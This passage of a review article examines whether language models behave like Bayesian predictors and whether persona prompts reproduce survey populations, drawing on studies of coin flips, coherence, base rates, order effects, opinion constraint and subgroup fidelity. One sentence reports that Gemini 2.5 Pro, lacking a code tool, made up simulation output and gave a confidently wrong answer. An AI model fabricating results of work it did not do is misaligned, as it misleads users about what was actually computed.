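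With 256 examples in the prompt, the excess loss relative to Bayesian predictions on coin flips was 0.020 bits per prediction for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 for Qwen2.5-14B. With four possible symbols instead of two, it was 0.039 and 0.022 bits. These losses are small, since the 7-billion-parameter model's loss on coin flips corresponds to a total variation distance of about 0.04 between its probabilities and the Bayesian ones. Chlon and colleagues mixed 1% of a uniform distribution into the models' forecasts to prevent extreme penalties, so the figures don't describe the raw output exactly.

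A good fit after 256 examples isn't strong evidence of Bayesian inference, because counting how often each symbol has appeared gives almost the same forecast by then. The two methods differ most when there are few examples. After one example with four possible symbols, counting puts all the probability on the symbol just seen, whereas the Qwen models kept up to 68% for the others. The smaller model's forecast was 3.3 bits closer to the Bayesian forecast than to the counting forecast, but only 0.001 bits closer at 256 examples. The results with few examples are therefore better evidence for a Bayesian reading, although the fit is looser there. Even after averaging over orders, the smaller model was 0.12 bits from the Bayesian forecast when it had four examples of the four-symbol task.

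Order sensitivity seems to come largely from the way transformers encode position. Small transformers that Chlon and colleagues trained without position information showed no order effect. In Qwen2.5-7B, restarting the position count at each example cut the variation between orders by a factor of about 21. But order sensitivity is a fault only when order is irrelevant to the task. On a task where the first example had a special meaning, restarting the count raised the model's loss from 0.12 to 0.66.

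This reply answers the objection about order better than the one about self-generated data. Chlon and colleagues score predictions of data supplied to the model. In the long paths that Falck and colleagues study, each flip the model generates becomes part of its evidence, so errors can build on one another. A small loss per prediction on supplied data doesn't rule this out.

Other coin experiments have found different sources of error. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found that models broadly follow Bayesian updates and go wrong mainly because their priors are poor. It also found that flips in the prompt outweigh an explicit instruction about the coin's bias. This fits Choi and Li's results for Llama 2, since a one-line persona is more like the instruction than the flips. *BayesBench* (2026) ran 100 flips for each of three coins. Models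 usually moved in the right direction, but smaller ones often stayed too close to 50% and larger ones frequently became overconfident, so the updating was at fault as well as the prior.

### What reasoning changes

Filbry, Melo and Gal (*From Prompts to Posteriors*, 2026) tested newer models, including some that can write out their reasoning before they answer. They first asked three models for probabilities of future events and looked for Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. Anyone whose probabilities break the basic rules will accept such a set. The rules were that the probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 100%, that a stricter condition can't be more likely than a looser one, and that two wordings of the same event must get the same probability.

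These are some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers when it got each question in a separate chat:

| First question | Answer | Second question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will China blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026? | 35% | Will it not do so? | 88% |
| Will Russia control at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026? | 60% | At least 75%? | 80% |
| Will direct conflict between India and Pakistan cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027? | 3% | Will the death toll reach four figures? | 10% |

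Ten scenarios tested each rule. With the questions in separate chats, the violation rate was above 50% for nearly every combination of model and rule. When the questions came one after another in a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Filbry and colleagues infer that the models can apply the rules but have no set of beliefs that carries over from one chat to the next.

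The high rates are partly due to a strict standard, which counts any deviation, however small, even though the models' answers were partly random. The scenarios about stricter conditions each had six thresholds, so a model could be inconsistent on any of 15 pairs. One pair of supposedly equivalent questions asked whether courts would "block" or "strike down" a postal voting rule, and a court can do the first without the second. But answers of 35% and 88% to opposite questions add up to 123%, which is too far from 100% to be a rounding error. Gemini and Gemma gave these incoherent answers with reasoning on, so reasoning alone doesn't make separate chats agree.

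Reasoning helped much more with updating. Filbry and colleagues built ProteinWorld, an environment in which a model must identify a fictional protein from up to six experiments. The prompt gives the prior and all the formulas needed to work out how likely each result is, so the correct answer can be calculated. They also used 20 Questions to compare a model's beliefs with what Bayes' rule implies given the model's own judgments about each animal.

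Without reasoning, all five models tested did badly in both ProteinWorld and 20 Questions. By the end, they gave the true answer a probability that was on average more than 30 percentage points below an ideal Bayesian player's. In one ProteinWorld example, Gemma 4 31B gave two candidate proteins 64% and 36%, when the correct figures were 97% and 3%. With reasoning, it calculated the likelihoods step by step and got both figures right. In 20 Questions, its updates stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

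A harder version of ProteinWorld has no exact formula for the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified random simulation as the way to solve it, but it couldn't run code and made up the output. It gave 85% to a protein whose true probability was 26%. When given a Python environment, it wrote a working simulation and came very close to the right answer.

These results show that a model can do Bayesian arithmetic when someone supplies the prior and the likelihoods. But the account of personas as implicit inference requires the model's next-token probabilities to shift correctly without any written calculation. The models in this study failed at that when they answered without reasoning. A sociodemographic prompt also gives a reasoning model no likelihoods to use.

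Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, conclude that the models themselves needn't be Bayesian. They note that pretrained models often violate exchangeability and the martingale property, and that prompting and inference methods only partly mitigate this. They propose leaving the Bayesian updating to a separate program that decides when to call each model.

### Base rates or resemblance?

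People often neglect the prior in Bayes' rule (the base rate) and judge by resemblance to a stereotype. Li and Rui (2024), in *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, tested six models for this error with a problem adapted from psychology. In the problem, psychologists have described 100 professors, and the model reads one description chosen at random, about a man called Jason. The model then gives the probability that Jason is a computer scientist rather than a humanities scholar. In one version, 75 of the professors are computer scientists, and in the other, 25 are.

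Nobody knows exactly how strongly a given description points to computer science, but the test doesn't require it. The description is identical in both versions, so it should multiply the odds by the same amount. The prior odds are 3 to 1 in one and 1 to 3 in the other, so the final odds must differ by a factor of 9. GPT-4o's answers were:

| Description of Jason | 75 computer scientists | 25 computer scientists | Ratio of odds |
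|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 75% | 25% | 9 |
| Typical of a computer scientist | 78% | 74% | 1.25 |
| Typical of a humanities scholar | 24% | 24% | 1.04 |

Four of the six models had a ratio at or near 9 for the neutral description, but all six had ratios between 1 and 2.6 for the stereotyped ones. If 78% was right with 75 computer scientists in the sample, the answer with 25 should have been 28%, not 74%. Most of the models used the base rate in the prompt when the description was neutral, but all six largely ignored it when the description suggested a type.

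Changing "indicate" to "compute" in the question could be enough to make the models apply Bayes' rule step by step. This fits the later finding that models do much better when they write out the calculation.

In a second test, the models had to supply the base rates themselves. They estimated how likely a man called Adam was to be a graduate student in agricultural and veterinary science, business or computer science, and rated how much he resembled students in each field. For all five models tested, the probability estimates had a correlation of 0.90 or higher with resemblance and a strongly negative correlation with the base rates. The negative correlation is partly a result of the test's design, because Li and Rui wrote Adam's description to fit the rarest field. GPT-4o's answers are stronger evidence. It put the share of students in that field at 2% to 4% when asked directly, but used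 figures between 10% and 30% when it worked out Adam's chances.

Persona prompts reverse Jason's problem, since the model is told the group and has to give an answer, rather than inferring the group from a description. Judging by resemblance could still distort the answer, because the view that sets a group apart is often not the one most of its members hold. If 30% of a group and 5% of everyone else hold a view, that view is stereotypical of the group even though 70% of its members don't hold it. Li and Rui didn't test this, so their study gives a reason to suspect such errors in personas but doesn't estimate their size.

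### From coins to personas

The rule about order also applies to persona prompts, but for a different reason. "Woman, Catholic" and "Catholic, woman" describe the same group of people, so P(agree | woman, Catholic) must equal P(agree | Catholic, woman). This doesn't follow from exchangeability, because sex and religion are not repeated observations of one thing, as coin flips are. If a survey simulation's results change with the order of the attributes, it can't be conditioning on the group alone.

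*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes each persona by 31 attributes in a fixed order, with 21 personal values last, just before the question. The paper acknowledges that its results may partly reflect this order. Testing every order of 31 attributes is impossible in practice, but the result of Chlon and colleagues suggests averaging the answer distributions over a few random orders. The expected log loss of the average is never higher than that of a single order picked at random.

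A good text predictor's answers might still depend on the order of the traits in a prompt, since somebody who mentions their religion first may well be more devout than somebody who mentions it last. But a researcher who shuffles survey variables doesn't intend their order to show how devout the person is.

The martingale tests apply less directly to persona prompts, because a single description is not a series of observations. If a researcher asks the same persona the same question in 1,000 separate chats, with the same settings, the answers are independent draws from one distribution, so they are exchangeable even if the percentages are completely wrong.

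The tests become relevant when earlier answers stay in the prompt. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) defines the martingale property for a model's own successive answers to a question, without assuming exchangeable data, so one could apply it to a persona prompt with no examples. It also applies to Madden's case, where the model generates respondents one after another. Later respondents may differ from earlier ones in any single run because the model updates on what it has already written, but the property requires that the average over many runs stay the same from the first respondent to the last. A simulated survey of 1,000 graduates in one chat would be as long as the sequences on which Llama 2 and Mistral drifted towards 1.

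## Do the answers for different personas fit together as one population?

A language model answers each persona prompt separately, so the answers need not describe a single set of people. Researchers can use the law of total probability to test whether they do.

### The answer for everyone must lie between the groups

Take a population of men and women in which w is the share of men. The law says:

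P(agree | everyone) = w × P(agree | men) + (1 − w) × P(agree | women)

Suppose a model gives a 40% chance of agreeing with a statement when prompted as a man, 60% as a woman and 70% as any adult. With equal numbers of men and women, the figure for all adults should be 50%, and any other mix would keep it between 40% and 60%. The three answers therefore can't describe one population of men and women, whatever the real share of men. Adding a small third group would hardly help. If 1% of adults were neither men nor women and all of them agreed, the figure for all adults could reach at most 60.4%.

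An answer that lies between the two groups can still cause trouble once there are several questions. These figures are invented:

| Question | Men | Women | Everyone | Share of men this requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 60% | 70% | −50% |
| Second | 40% | 60% | 55% | 25% |
| Third | 30% | 50% | 35% | 75% |

The second and third rows are each possible alone, but not together, because the share of men in a population doesn't depend on the question.

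### Men, women and the "average" person

*Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2026) turns these two requirements into tests. The weak test requires the average opinion to lie anywhere between those of men and women. The strong test requires the same weighting of men and women to work for every claim within a topic.

The models used a six-point scale to rate how much a claim might harm specific groups. Fact-checkers could use these ratings to decide which claims to review first. Each model answered as a man, as a woman and as an average person. Neumann and colleagues tried four wordings for the average person because there is no standard way to ask for an average opinion. The main results cover claims on abortion, Black Americans, illegal immigration and LGBTQ issues.

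Few of the 96 combinations of model, topic and wording passed. Twelve passed the weak test when it required the average to lie between the groups on at least 80% of a topic's claims, and 2 passed when it required at least 90%. Nineteen passed the strong test.

A coherent model can easily fail the weak test, though. A model that gives exactly the same distribution of ratings for all three personas is perfectly coherent, but each mean rating comes from a limited number of samples, so the "average" persona's mean will fall between the other two only about a third of the time. Some newer models are close to this. On abortion claims, GPT-5-mini's mean ratings as a man and as a woman differed by 0.1 points, compared with 2.4 points for one version of GPT-3.5. The test is fairer to that version of GPT-3.5, which did somewhat better. With one of the four wordings, it passed the weak test on three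 of the four topics, although only at a threshold of 70%, and passed the strong test only on abortion.

Sampling noise probably also explains why more combinations passed the strong test than the weak one at 80%. With exact probabilities this couldn't happen, because any answer that fits a fixed weight also lies between the two groups' answers. The strong test allows for some of the noise by comparing a model's ratings with simulated mixtures of its ratings as men and women. But it can be too lenient. On claims about Black Americans, Amazon's Titan model passed it with every possible weight, from all women to all men, so the pass is poor evidence that the model's answers reflect any particular population.

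The results of the two tests differed most clearly when Neumann and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 examples of human ratings for the most similar claims. The model then met 88% of the weak test's thresholds across the four topics but passed the strong test on none of them. The average persona's ratings usually fell between those of men and women, but the implied share of men varied from claim to claim. Fine-tuning on human ratings improved the model's fidelity on gender gaps but made its answers less coherent. The gaps between men and women no longer differed significantly from the human gaps on any topic, but the model met only 19% of the weak test's thresholds, against 44% with ordinary persona prompts.

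### Adding religion to the persona

Li and colleagues compared answers across more levels of detail. They asked GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1 about abortion law and about policy on unauthorized immigrants, first with no persona, then with the persona's sex, and then adding race, education and religion one at a time. To compare the levels, they averaged the detailed personas' answers using weights from the 2020 American National Election Studies.

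On abortion, the levels disagreed badly. With up to three attributes, the dominant answer of GPT-4 and the largest Llama was that the law should always leave abortion to the woman's choice. With religion added, the dominant answer of the combined personas became that the law should permit abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life. About 50% of the survey's respondents chose the first option and 23% the second, before weighting. So the most detailed personas, which a researcher might expect to be the most realistic, added up to the less realistic electorate. (Mentioning religion may affect an answer in ways that go beyond what it reveals about the respondent.)

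Does this prove that the models are incoherent? Not quite, because the survey's weights need not be the weights implicit in the model's broader answers. Say that personas with a religion choose free choice 10% of the time and personas without one 95% of the time. These percentages are invented, but about 66% of the respondents did name a religion. With those weights, the detailed personas add up to

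0.66 × 0.10 + 0.34 × 0.95 ≈ 0.39

If the model gives 85% when the prompt omits religion, the two figures are far apart, but the model could still be coherent. An answer of 85% is right for a population in which only 12% have a religion, so its answers could describe a much more secular public, perhaps one that resembles the people who write online. Only an answer above 95% or below 10% would rule out every possible mix of religious and nonreligious people.

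Li and colleagues make the comparison using only the survey's weights. The switch on abortion therefore shows that the answers don't fit together as the American electorate, but not whether they would fit some other population. The mismatch with the electorate is enough to damage survey simulation, because the estimate for the whole electorate would depend on how many attributes the researcher chose to include.

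Li and colleagues also compare levels by an accuracy score, which multiplies the model's probability for each option by the share of the group that chose it, and adds up the products:

U = Σ pⱼ qⱼ

Here pⱼ is the group's share for option j and qⱼ is the model's. The score is the chance that a random member of the group and a random answer from the model agree. When GPT-4 answered as a woman, the score was about 0.5 if the prompt gave only her sex, and about 0.35 if the researchers combined the answers of personas with all four attributes.

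Different scores imply different distributions, but different distributions can also get the same score. If a group splits 50%, 25% and 25% over three options, a model that answers 50%, 50% and 0% scores 0.375, and so does one that answers 50%, 0% and 50%. The score also doesn't reward matching a group's percentages. On abortion, an exact copy of each group's real distribution would score 0.44 on average, weighted by group size, while GPT-4 scored 0.49 and always giving each group's most common answer would score 0.56. Comparing the distributions directly, for example by total variation distance, is a better test of consistency.

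The levels agreed much better on immigration, but this was because the models' answers varied too little. In nearly every group, GPT-4 and the two larger Llama models put more than 95% of the probability on a single answer. Only about 30% of the groups in the survey were that concentrated on one answer. A model that gives everybody the same answer passes any test of coherence, since every weighted average of identical answers is that same answer. Li and colleagues warn about this and recommend checking consistency and variety together.

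Some researchers suspect that models favour the most common answer within each group. If so, a model's answers could be incoherent even if it had accurate information about every group. Suppose that men split 50%, 10% and 40% over options A, B and C, and that women split 10%, 50% and 40%. With equal numbers of men and women, the whole population splits 30%, 30% and 40%. A model that always gave the most common answer would choose A when prompted as a man, B when prompted as a woman and C when prompted as an adult of unspecified gender. These answers don't fit together, because if all men chose A and all women chose B, nobody in the combined population would choose C.

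### Filling in the answers in reverse order

A simulated respondent usually has to answer more than one question. If a researcher generates the answers one at a time and uses each as information for the next, the order shouldn't matter. For two answers B and C from a person whose answer A is already known:

P(B, C | A) = P(B | A) × P(C | A, B) = P(C | A) × P(B | A, C)

The two products use different conditional probabilities, so a model's answers can easily make them unequal. Without A, for example, suppose a model gives 50% for having credit-card debt and 40% for having a car loan among people with such debt. Then 20% of people have both. Asked in the other order, the model gives 40% for a car loan and 75% for credit-card debt among people with a car loan. That means 30% have both, so no population can match all four figures.

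A disagreement like this sets a minimum on the error, even when nobody knows the truth. If 25% of people really have both kinds of debt, each order is five points off, and any other true figure puts one of them further off. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*, give the general version. Let P and Q be the distributions over all combinations of answers from the two orders, H the true distribution, and D the total variation distance between P and Q. Going from P to Q by way of H can't be shorter than going directly, so

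D ≤ TV(P, H) + TV(Q, H) ≤ 2 × max{TV(P, H), TV(Q, H)}

max{TV(P, H), TV(Q, H)} ≥ D/2

At least one of the two simulated populations must therefore be wrong by D/2 or more.

Wu and Xiao tested Jev, TypeSafe's commercial model, which returns a probability for each answer option. They used 20 two-option questions from five waves of the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, and ran both orders on two sets of three questions. In each set, the survey supplied the distribution of the first answer and the model supplied the rest.

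One set was about race. The model was told whether a respondent thought that people see discrimination where there is none or overlook it where it exists. It then had to predict whether the respondent considered race relations good or bad, and whether they wanted people to focus on different groups' unique experiences or on what the groups have in common. Reversing the order of the last two questions shifted 11.9% of the simulated population's probability, so at least one order had to be wrong by at least about 6.0%. The other set covered investments, credit-card debt and car loans. Its shift was 8.8%, and the minimum error was 4.4%.

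Jev's probabilities vary a little from one request to the next, so Wu and Xiao made every request three times. Across all combinations of these responses, the gap ranged from 8.6% to 15.0% for race and from 6.5% to 11.2% for the debts.

The bound was a very loose guide to the actual error. Compared with the survey, the race simulation was wrong by 30.7% in one order and 24.2% in the other. A simpler procedure, which predicts each later answer from the first one alone, gives the same result in any order, and it was still wrong by 23.1%. A large gap between orders proves that something is wrong, but the answers can still be wrong when the gap is small, because both orders may share the same mistake.

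An overall error figure can also hide a large error in the result a researcher most needs. In the debt simulation, letting the model use its own generated answer about credit-card debt reduced the total error from 15.3% to 13.5%. But only 16.1% of the simulated people had both kinds of debt, compared with 28.0% of real people, which would be a serious flaw in a study of financial vulnerability.

Wu and Xiao's study is careful but narrow. They tested one version of one commercial model, chose the questions partly in response to earlier results, and reversed the order in only two cases. They say the study can't show how common such failures are. The surveys are public, so they may have been in Jev's training data. The requests also told Jev to predict the recorded answer of a randomly chosen respondent rather than to speak as that person. A chatbot playing a persona might do better or worse,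 but the same test would work if the researcher could obtain its answer probabilities.

### Opinions that go together too neatly

Answers can be coherent and still misrepresent how opinions go together in a population. Suppose half of a population supports a climate tax, half supports stricter gun laws, and 30% support both. A simulation could match the percentage for each question but have 48% supporting both. This breaks no rule of probability, but 96% of the simulated people who support the tax would also support stricter gun laws, compared with 60% in the real population.

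In political science, constraint is the extent to which a person's opinion on one issue predicts their opinions on others. It is rather weak in most people. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, gave 28 language models demographic personas and compared their answers to 52 questions about attitudes with those of US adults in the 2024 General Social Survey. They estimated how strongly the answers to each pair of questions were correlated. One of their measures is the share of all variation that falls along a single dimension, such as left to right. Another summarizes how strongly the answers depend on one another overall.

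The personas' opinions were substantially more constrained than people's. The main dimension accounted for more of the variation than it does in the human data, and the weaker patterns that cut across it in people were missing. Holding the persona's traits constant also reduced constraint far more in the models than in people. Among simulated respondents with the same demographic profile, little remains to connect one respondent's views on different subjects, whereas a real person also has a history that affects many of their opinions at once.

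Some of this may come from the usual way of running simulations. Let X and Y be the answers to two questions and c the persona. The covariance of X and Y, which measures how far they rise and fall together, has two parts:

Cov(X, Y) = Cov(E[X | c], E[Y | c]) + E[Cov(X, Y | c)]

The first part comes from differences between the personas' average answers, and the second comes from people with the same profile who differ in related ways. If a researcher asks each question in a separate chat, a persona's answers are independent draws and the second part is zero, so the traits must account for all of the correlation. This could explain why holding the traits constant has such a large effect. It doesn't explain why total constraint exceeds the human level, because removing the second part would usually weaken correlations between opinions that go together. The personas' average answers must be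 too strongly correlated across questions, or individual answers must vary too little around those averages, or both.

Other studies find the same pattern with different surveys. *Answering the persona, not the person* compares the answers of 14,000 personas to 15 attitude questions with those of the Europeans whose attributes they copy. It measures the number of effective dimensions in the answers, which would be 15 if all the answers were unrelated and 1 if a single dimension determined them all. The number was 9.7 for people, 5.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.3 for GPT-5-mini. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) uses the General Social Survey and reports that political views explain about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles among people, but 60% to 69% in the models. For confidence in banks, political views explain 1.5% of the variation among people and up to 67% in the models.

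*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) measures constraint in more recent models on three US surveys. Opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and health care for veterans, were correlated 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly in the models' answers as in people's, while two human samples differed from each other by at most 8%. The highest figure, from OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, isn't strictly comparable with the rest because that model answered all of a persona's questions in one reply, so earlier answers could influence later ones.

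The models' answers are usually too constrained across a whole questionnaire, but that is a poor guide to any particular pair of questions. Among the pairs of answers that Wu and Xiao examined, some were too closely connected and others not closely enough. Jev predicted that 16% of men who said they had traditional values would consider men and women similar in what they are good at in the workplace, when 56% did. For men without traditional values, it predicted 81%, and 78% did. The gap between the two groups was therefore 65 points in Jev's predictions and 22 among people. But Jev underestimated the connection between expecting race relations to improve and expecting public education to improve. The odds ratio, which is 1 when two answers are unrelated, was 7.5 among people and 2.6 in the model.

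One remedy is to make the answers more random, since noise weakens every correlation. Bang and colleagues tried higher temperatures, instructions to avoid the party line, and longer backstories. On Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, these measures lowered the correlations but also made the simulated people inconsistent. When real respondents answered the same questions twice, ten days apart, they switched sides of the scale in 8% of cases, compared with 15% to 18% for the simulated ones. A researcher who surveyed the simulated people twice would find about double the real amount of opinion change, even though nothing had happened between the surveys.

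## How closely do persona answers match the groups they name?

The first large comparisons of persona answers with real people's answers were very encouraging. Later studies found that persona answers match a whole population much better than they match the groups within it, and that the match depends heavily on the question and the attributes in the prompt.

### GPT-3 and the American voter

Argyle and colleagues set four criteria for algorithmic fidelity. Readers shouldn't be able to tell the model's answers from people's, and should be able to infer the persona's traits from the answers. The answers should follow naturally from the backstory, and the relationships between ideas, demographics and behaviour should match those in human data.

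To test the first two criteria, the researchers used a survey in which Americans had listed four words to describe Republicans and four to describe Democrats. They wrote a first-person backstory for each respondent and had GPT-3 complete the lists. One strongly Republican persona described Democrats as liberal, socialist, communist and atheist. They then paid 2,873 people to judge 7,675 lists. The judges thought 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's came from humans. They guessed the writer's party correctly for 60.1% of the human lists and 52.8% of GPT-3's, compared with 33% for random guessing.

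The next study came closer to testing a conditional distribution. Argyle and colleagues wrote a backstory for each respondent in the American National Election Studies from up to ten facts about that person, ending with "In 2016, I voted for" (or 2012 or 2020). They then measured the probabilities GPT-3 gave to the two main candidates.

| Election | Republican share in the survey | Republican share from GPT-3 | Individual votes predicted correctly |
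|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 40.4% | 39.1% | 85% |
| 2016 | 47.7% | 43.2% | 87% |
| 2020 | 41.2% | 47.2% | 89% |

The 2020 result is notable because GPT-3's training data ended in 2019. But the backstories included the respondent's party and ideology, which nearly determine many Americans' votes. GPT-3 predicted 97% of strong partisans' votes correctly in all three years. For independents who leaned towards neither party, its accuracy was not much better than a coin toss, at 59%, 62% and 53%.

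Argyle and colleagues compared GPT-3 with individual votes by counting every predicted probability of voting Republican above 50% as a Republican vote. This discards the exact probabilities, so the comparison can't show whether they match the share of each group that voted Republican, as they should under the conditional reading.

In a third study, GPT-3 received a respondent's real answers to eleven questions and predicted the twelfth. The strength of the relationships between answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed from the human data by only 0.026 on average, but positive and negative differences can cancel out in that average. This result is compatible with Barrie and Cerina's later finding that simulated opinions are too tightly linked, because their personas included only demographic traits and none of a real person's answers.

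### Similar averages, different relationships

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, repeated the exercise with ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo, a post-trained model. They built personas from 7,530 respondents to the 2016 and 2020 election studies and generated about 30 simulated respondents for each persona. Each simulated respondent rated social and political groups on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). For 11 of the groups, the researchers could compare these ratings with those from real respondents.

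In Bisbee and colleagues' study, ChatGPT's average ratings of all 11 groups were within one standard deviation of the human averages. That is a loose standard because people's ratings vary widely, but ChatGPT also put the groups in roughly the right order. The match was worse when respondents were separated by party and race, with some averages off by 10 to 20 points. Simulated Democrats, for example, liked liberals more and conservatives less than real Democrats did, so a researcher would have overestimated how hostile the country was.

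They also ran regressions on both sets of ratings. A regression coefficient estimates how much the ratings differ between people who differ in one attribute but are alike in the others. This is a difference between conditional averages, which a persona prompt is supposed to reproduce. Of the coefficients from the simulated data, 48% differed significantly from the human ones. Of those, 32% had the opposite sign, so the simulation got the direction of the relationship wrong in about 15% of all cases.

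Accuracy depended mostly on the political attributes. Removing age, sex, race, marital status, education and income from the prompt left the average error almost unchanged. Removing party, ideology, voter registration and interest in politics raised the error sharply for ratings of the parties, liberals, conservatives, Muslims, and gays and lesbians. GPT-3's success at predicting votes is therefore rather weak evidence for sociodemographic prompts, which normally leave out politics.

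Bisbee and colleagues consider their test easy for ChatGPT because it used a famous American survey from before the end of the model's training data. The results changed when they reran a prompt in July 2023, three months after the first run, because OpenAI had updated the model.

Newer models still have trouble with subgroups. FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) cites a test by G. Elliott Morris and the polling firm Verasight, in which models missed the real figures for approval of Donald Trump and for congressional voting intentions by 4 to 23 percentage points. The average error was about 8 points for the main demographic groups and reached 15 points for Black respondents on disapproval of Trump. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result. However, *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin,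 2026) also reports weak subgroup results from a comparison of 18 models with a large US election survey.

### How much the attributes can explain

A persona can't predict an answer that has little to do with the person's attributes. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, measured this limit with R², the share of the variation in people's answers that a regression on their attributes explains. Across ten datasets in which people rated texts for qualities such as toxicity, politeness and irony, the raters' attributes explained at most 10.6% of the variation in any dataset. For the 2012 presidential vote, attributes that included attitudes and behaviour explained 72%.

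Hu and Collier then added the raters' attributes to prompts for six models, using samples from four of the datasets. The gains were mostly small and varied by model. In the irony data, attributes explained about 9% of the variation, but adding them to the prompt improved the models' predictions by only one percentage point on average.

On a set of toxicity ratings, adding personas raised the share of variation explained by the base model Llama-2-70b's predictions from 17% to 40%. Probably little of this gain came from information about the raters, because their attributes explained only 3% of the variation in that sample. The regression behind the 3% figure ignores interactions between attributes, so the true figure may be somewhat higher, but hardly enough to account for a gain of 23 points. Perhaps the longer prompt helped by specifying the task more clearly. GPT-4, which did well without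 personas, fell from 56% to 53% with them.

Hu and Collier found that persona prompts worked better on survey questions where the attributes explained more of the variation in people's answers, and that this relationship was linear. In the best case, a 70-billion-parameter model captured 81% of the variation that a regression trained on the human answers could explain. This is impressive for a model that had seen none of those answers in its prompt. The 81% is a share of what the regression explained, so if the regression explained half of all variation, the model would explain about 40%.

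Persona prompts can also be correct to have small effects. If men and women rate a text almost identically, P(rating | man) is almost the same as P(rating | woman), and a faithful model's ratings should barely change with the persona's sex. A fidelity test should therefore check that personas change the answers where groups differ, and only there.

### Adding more attributes

In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) tested whether models match survey respondents' answers better with a detailed persona than with none. They gave two models 31 questions from the US part of the World Values Survey, which yielded more than 70,000 respondent-question pairs. The personas had up to eight attributes, including age, education, income and religion. Random guessing would match a respondent's answer 27.3% of the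 time.

| Prompt | Llama-2-13B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 37.0% | 39.1% |
| Persona | 36.6% | 39.8% |

According to the paper's abstract, performance was significantly worse in many cases, but neither of these overall differences is statistically significant. Personas made little difference on most questions. The groups with the largest changes tended to be the smallest, such as a group of four farm owners, where a few answers can change the figure a lot.

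The two models are weak by current standards. Scoring by exact matches also has the same flaw as Li and colleagues' accuracy score, because a model scores higher by always giving a group's most common answer than by reproducing the group's percentages. So these results show that personas hardly helped the models predict individuals' answers, but not whether personas improved the distributions.

In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) looked for the best number of attributes to include in a prompt. They asked five models with 3 to 12 billion parameters how a person with certain attributes would rate a text or what emotion that person would assign to it. For each of five datasets, they tried every combination of the five to nine attributes available. Their main measure of agreement was Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

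On toxicity, four of the five models did best when the prompt included one to three demographic attributes. Mistral-7B's agreement rose from 0.276 with no attributes to 0.323 when the prompt gave LGBTQ status and political affiliation. The prompt with all eight attributes was never the best. On politeness, four models did best with no attributes, and adding race lowered Llama's agreement from 0.349 to 0.252. In the emotion task, adding age raised Mistral's accuracy by 12.9 points, but Gemma and DeepSeek did worse with every demographic prompt.

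Kamruzzaman and colleagues conclude that too many attributes hurt. Part of this pattern comes from their method of comparing the best combination of each size. Eight attributes form 28 pairs and 56 sets of three, but only one full set. If all 255 combinations were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the full set would have a 1 in 255 chance of coming first. Their finding that the full set was significantly worse on toxicity for most models is better evidence.

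Kamruzzaman and colleagues also found no significant relationship between how strongly an attribute influenced people's ratings and how much it helped the models. This seems to conflict with Hu and Collier, who found that more informative attributes make personas more useful. But Hu and Collier compared survey questions, whereas Kamruzzaman and colleagues compared only five to nine attributes within each task, so their test could easily miss a real relationship.

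### Which groups personas help

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested the conditional reading more directly in *LLM-as-a-Demographic* by comparing whole distributions. They used 43,402 ratings by 971 people, who judged on a five-point scale how intimate, offensive or polite 7,210 texts were. For each text, the researchers recorded the probabilities that 23 open-weight models assigned to the five answers, first without a persona and then with a persona that had one or two attributes. They compared both distributions with the real group's ratings.

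The similarity score is 1 when two distributions are identical and 0 when they put all their probability at opposite ends of the scale. For example, four women rated a comment about abortion laws. Two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one found it very offensive. When prompted to answer as a woman, Llama 70B put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all" and scored 0.67, compared with 0.64 without the persona. Four ratings are too few to measure what women think of one comment, so the conclusions depend on averages over many texts.

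Without a persona, the models' answers were closest to those of White and college-educated raters. Adding a persona improved the average match for 10 of 11 base models. Of the 12 instruction-tuned models, five improved, two stayed the same and five got worse.

Those averages combine groups with different results. In the instruction-tuned models, personas brought the answers closer to the ratings of men and White people, but further from those of women and of Black and Asian people. The largest drops were on offensiveness, where the score fell by 0.074 for Black raters and by 0.087 for Black women. The drop for Black women is equivalent to moving 35% of the probability one step further from their ratings.

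Occhipinti and colleagues also compared the change in a model's average rating with the group's real difference from all raters. These are the results for offensiveness in the instruction-tuned models, with ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

| Group | Real difference | Change caused by the persona |
|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
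| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |

They conclude that the personas elicit stereotypes. The result for women supports this, because women's ratings were close to the average, so the persona should have changed almost nothing. The result for Black raters is more complicated, because the persona moved the ratings in the right direction, though about 50% too far, yet made the match worse.

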